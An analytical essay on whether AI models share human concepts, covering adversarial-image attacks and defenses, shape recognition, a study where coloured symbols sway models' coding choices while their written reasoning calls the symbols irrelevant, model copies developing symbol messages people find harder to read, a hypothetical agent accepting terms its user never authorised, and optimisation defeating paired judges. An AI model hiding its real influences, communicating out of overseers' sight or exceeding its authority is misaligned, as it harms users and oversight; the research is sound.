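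The essay's author cares about this question mainly because it bears on morality. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, learned a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, training a capable model on human data may be enough to teach it something close to goodness. But if different learners arrive at the same concept only under narrow conditions, a model's concept could match the human one in many situations and still fail once a powerful system optimises for it. The author doesn't know which is true, but thinks the second possibility makes further reinforcement learning, and any plan to hand decisions over to AI systems, more dangerous.

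Commenters also disagreed about this. One guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably arrive at the human concept of good, though the concept might be natural for any agent trying to predict humans. Another argued that moral instincts evolved in primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, so all human cultures would share the concept but intelligent ants might not. A third answered that instincts and concepts are separate, since people have concepts of pure egoism and pure altruism without being purely egoistic or purely altruistic. A model could then learn the concept of good from text without having the instinct. This would help it recognise goodness but would not give it a reason to be good.

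### Adversarial images

The essay's main evidence concerns pictures. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In a common test, the attacker may change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) argue in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that such images exist because the classifier sorts pictures largely, but not exactly, as people do. An ordinary test measures agreement on most cases, so testing agreement on all of them requires an active search for counterexamples.

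Their remedy imitated the eye, which never sees an object as a single sharp frame. They gave the network four copies of every picture, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, each with added noise and a small random shift. They also combined predictions from the network's inner layers, which were often still "dog" after an attack had changed the final output to "car". The network then labelled about 72 per cent of attacked pictures correctly on a test with 10 categories, and 48 per cent on a test with 100, although it had never trained on attacked pictures.

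The alterations that fooled the network made sense to people. An attack turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow, and turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. The essay concludes that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants are convergent, provided the network has to recognise things at several scales.

A stronger attack removed most of that robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the published code and got 62 and 48 per cent under the original attack. Under their own, accuracy fell to 11 and 14 per cent. An attacker normally improves a picture in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the score of the wrong label. The network's randomness and its rule for combining verdicts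 had made those directions unreliable, so the standard attack got stuck. Zhang and colleagues averaged out the randomness and planned the attack on a version with a simpler rule. (An early version of their report exaggerated the damage because of a bug, which Fort found. These are the corrected figures.)

Some of the alterations they found still looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others didn't. A model can evidently use many of the features people use and also respond to others that people don't notice. An undefended classifier usually gets almost nothing right under such an attack, so the design may have helped a little. But the essay's argument depends on the earlier figures, and its claim that processing images at several scales brings a model's concepts dramatically closer to human ones now looks too strong.

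According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is the only practical defence of this type that has held up. It involves attacking the model during training and teaching it the right label for each altered picture. This works for elephants because anyone can supply the label, but with consent, the hard cases are those where people are deceived or disagree.

### Outlines without fur

Models can respond to unfamiliar pictures differently from people, even without an adversarial attack. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes an experiment that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published in *iScience* in September 2026. They compared people with more than 200 vision networks of many designs, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were solid black silhouettes, and some were patches of texture,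 such as fur, with no outline. Others were filled with small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed its overall shape.

No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* adds that the networks sometimes mistook altered pictures for crossword puzzles. In ordinary photographs, a cat's fur and outline nearly always appear together, so a network that relies on the fur will agree with people who rely on the outline. A home robot might encounter an outline without surface texture, such as a child seen only as a dark shape behind a frosted glass door.

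Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people correctly classified objects by their outline in 87 per cent of trials, compared with 35 per cent for five leading networks. However, the people's instructions told them whether to judge by shape or by texture, while the networks only gave each label a probability. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the architecture of the most common kind of vision network and argues that more data won't help. In a study reported in BIFOLD's *Rethinking how models "see"*, researchers in Berlin and Trento question whether these networks are biased towards texture, because the usual test infers that bias from which half of a hybrid image a network's label matches.

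Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks trained on sequences of views together with information about the viewer's own motion. These networks were the first to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. This is some of the best evidence that a modality related to action can remove a real difference between models and people, but it concerns the shapes of objects, and the researchers did not search for the networks' worst mistakes.

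### A red heart

Pictures can also influence a model in ways that have no counterpart in its text. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, a Google DeepMind study from October, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to solve a simple programming problem. It can be solved equally well by recursion, in which a function calls itself, or by iteration, in which the program repeats a loop. With no picture, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 used iteration in all 20 attempts. When the prompt included a red heart and an instruction to look at it, both used recursion every time. A yellow tick raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's use of recursion from 40 to 90 per cent.

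In tests of 288 coloured symbols, each model responded to a different set. Random noise and ordinary photographs had little or no effect, and words mostly had little effect either. When a phrase such as "an image of a yellow heart" replaced the picture, its effects were at most weakly correlated with the picture's (between −0.05 and 0.31, depending on the model). Testing a model's concepts in text would therefore miss most of these associations.

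Asking the model what a symbol means would also miss them. When the researchers asked whether each symbol meant recursion or iteration, the answers correlated only weakly with the symbols' effects (0.22 to 0.31). Gemini's written reasoning described the symbol as irrelevant in 71.5 per cent of the cases where the researchers counted it as having an effect. That percentage is uncertain because they counted a change of as few as two solutions in 20, which chance could often produce, although chance can't explain a change from none to 20.

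Some symbols influenced Claude's choice between two correct programs even when the researchers inserted them without comment. These effects were as large as when they told Claude to look at the picture, though the symbols that produced them were often different. The influence therefore doesn't depend entirely on an instruction to look, which anyone might take as a hint. This choice is harmless, but an agent that works from screenshots will see many symbols, such as hearts and arrows, and they could influence choices that matter more.

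In the same study, one copy of a model chose symbols to convey an idea or a short story to another copy, which had to pick the right answer from a list. The sender got feedback and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of turns. Seven volunteers then tried to interpret the symbols. For ideas, their accuracy fell from 57 per cent on the first, failed attempts to 40 per cent on the final, successful ones, and for stories it fell from 78 to 56 per cent. Selecting symbols that worked on the model had apparently made them harder for people to understand, though seven people are too few for a firm conclusion. When the models could draw freely, their pictures stayed easy to read, perhaps because a drawing of a knight and a dragon leaves less room for a private meaning than a row of coloured shapes.

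### Concepts that change

A test of agreement covers only one version of a model in one setting. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that a goal stated in the prompt changes how a model represents a picture, and that this change affects its answers. Mismatches can also differ between versions. Tartaglini and colleagues found that less capable models were more easily swayed by noise and ordinary photographs, while the leading models largely ignored these but responded to particular symbols. Pictures that exposed an old model's mistakes could therefore make its successor look safer than it is.

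Learning more can also split a concept in two. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function normally stopped within minutes of one another, so doctors seldom had to decide which one defined death. Ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead. Electrodes on the scalp helped doctors identify these patients, but no reading could settle whether they should count as dead. If one of a model's concepts splits in a similar way, the model may keep the meaning that people would drop.

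People's concepts also change, sometimes becoming more like the models'. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. If people pick up ways of sorting things along with the words, agreement could rise even if no model has learned human concepts any better.

### Cases nobody has judged

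Some future cases will have no human verdicts to learn from. Suppose a program continues a dead woman's memories and personality, and its owner deletes a copy made ten minutes ago. People haven't settled whether the copy was a person or whether deleting it harmed anyone. Or suppose a man tells his AI agent to book the earliest appointment at a clinic. The agent reads and accepts forty pages of terms that he hasn't read, which let the clinic sell his medical records.

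A recording of the agent's screen would show the same click on "I agree" whatever the man had authorised. The closest precedents are the written rules on powers of attorney and on employees who sign contracts for their firms, which a text-only model can learn. These precedents differ on when one person can agree for another. A company can be bound by a contract its director never read, but an assistant normally can't agree to surgery on behalf of a competent adult.

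Adding modalities can even make such a case more ambiguous. Suppose that in a model's training text, every person can talk, remember and plan, and nothing else can do any of these things. Seven simple rules for "person" fit the text, each requiring one, two or all three abilities. The digital woman has all three, so every rule counts her as a person. If we add video in which every person also has a human face and a human body, and nothing else has either, there are five features and 31 rules that fit. The 24 rules that require a face, a body or both exclude her, and only the original seven still count her as a person.

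Real text also mentions faces and bodies, and a real model doesn't give every rule equal weight. But the example shows why more information about familiar cases may not settle an unfamiliar one. The video added features that had always occurred alongside the old ones, and the new case is hard because the two sets no longer occur together. Only further judgements from people could establish which features matter.

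Evidence from monkeys suggests that a full set of senses wouldn't supply those judgements either. Monkeys see, hear, touch and act from birth, and *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) reports that they can extend many visual distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, to new pictures. But they fail on distinctions defined by culture, which makes them more like networks trained on images alone than like people. Culture will also partly decide whether a digital copy is a person.

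Grounding should help more when the object is new but the harm is familiar. A robot that has learned how hinges and hands move could work out that the hinge of an unfamiliar folding chair might crush a finger, and nobody would dispute that this is harmful.

### Whether modalities can check one another

Supporters of multimodal training have a better answer to the problem of optimisation. A model that overrates a plan described in text may not overrate the same plan shown on video, so developers could require a high score on both. In the hospital example, suppose the system uses the lower score from two such judges, each as accurate as the original. A bad plan can now beat the good ones only if both judges overrate it. If their errors are independent, the chance of a bad plan winning among 1,000 plans falls from 99 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

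The improvement shrinks quickly if the judges make the same mistakes. If just a tenth of the plans that one judge overrates are also overrated by the other, the chance of choosing an overrated plan goes back up to about 40 per cent. The improvement also shrinks in a longer search, and among 100,000 plans even independent judges would choose an overrated one about 92 per cent of the time.

Checks within one model are unlikely to be independent, because a goal in the prompt changes how the model represents the picture that is supposed to check the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also cites findings that vision-language models often answer without using the image, and that audio models answer questions about a voice from the transcript. Its own tests are more encouraging in that, when image and text conflicted, the models shifted their reliance towards the more reliable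 of the two, though by less than an ideal observer would.

Training on the same data is another source of mistakes that models share. Vision-language models have trouble with simple tasks such as identifying geometric shapes. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) suggests this may be because captions name many objects but seldom describe the size, shape and position of lines, so models don't learn to recognise these features well. Using two separate models wouldn't necessarily solve this, because adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others but not people, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan note.

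Their own network was an attempt at mutual checking. A label needed support from several layers, so one overconfident layer couldn't decide it alone. The network withstood the standard attack but mostly failed against one that targeted all the layers at once. A planning system that searches for plans both judges approve is making the same kind of attack, even if no one intends it.

If developers instead stopped the system whenever the judges disagreed, it would stop constantly, because vision and language models already disagree about much of the fine detail in harmless pictures. The staff would soon want to allow more disagreement before stopping it.

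Some mistakes also affect every modality because the deciding fact isn't in any of the recordings, as with the lie about Sophia's insurance. If a nurse gave the sedative an hour earlier in another room, the camera, the microphone and the transcript all support the wrong verdict. Asking the patient again the next day would expose the mistake, unless the system had also been choosing plans based on the answer she would give then.
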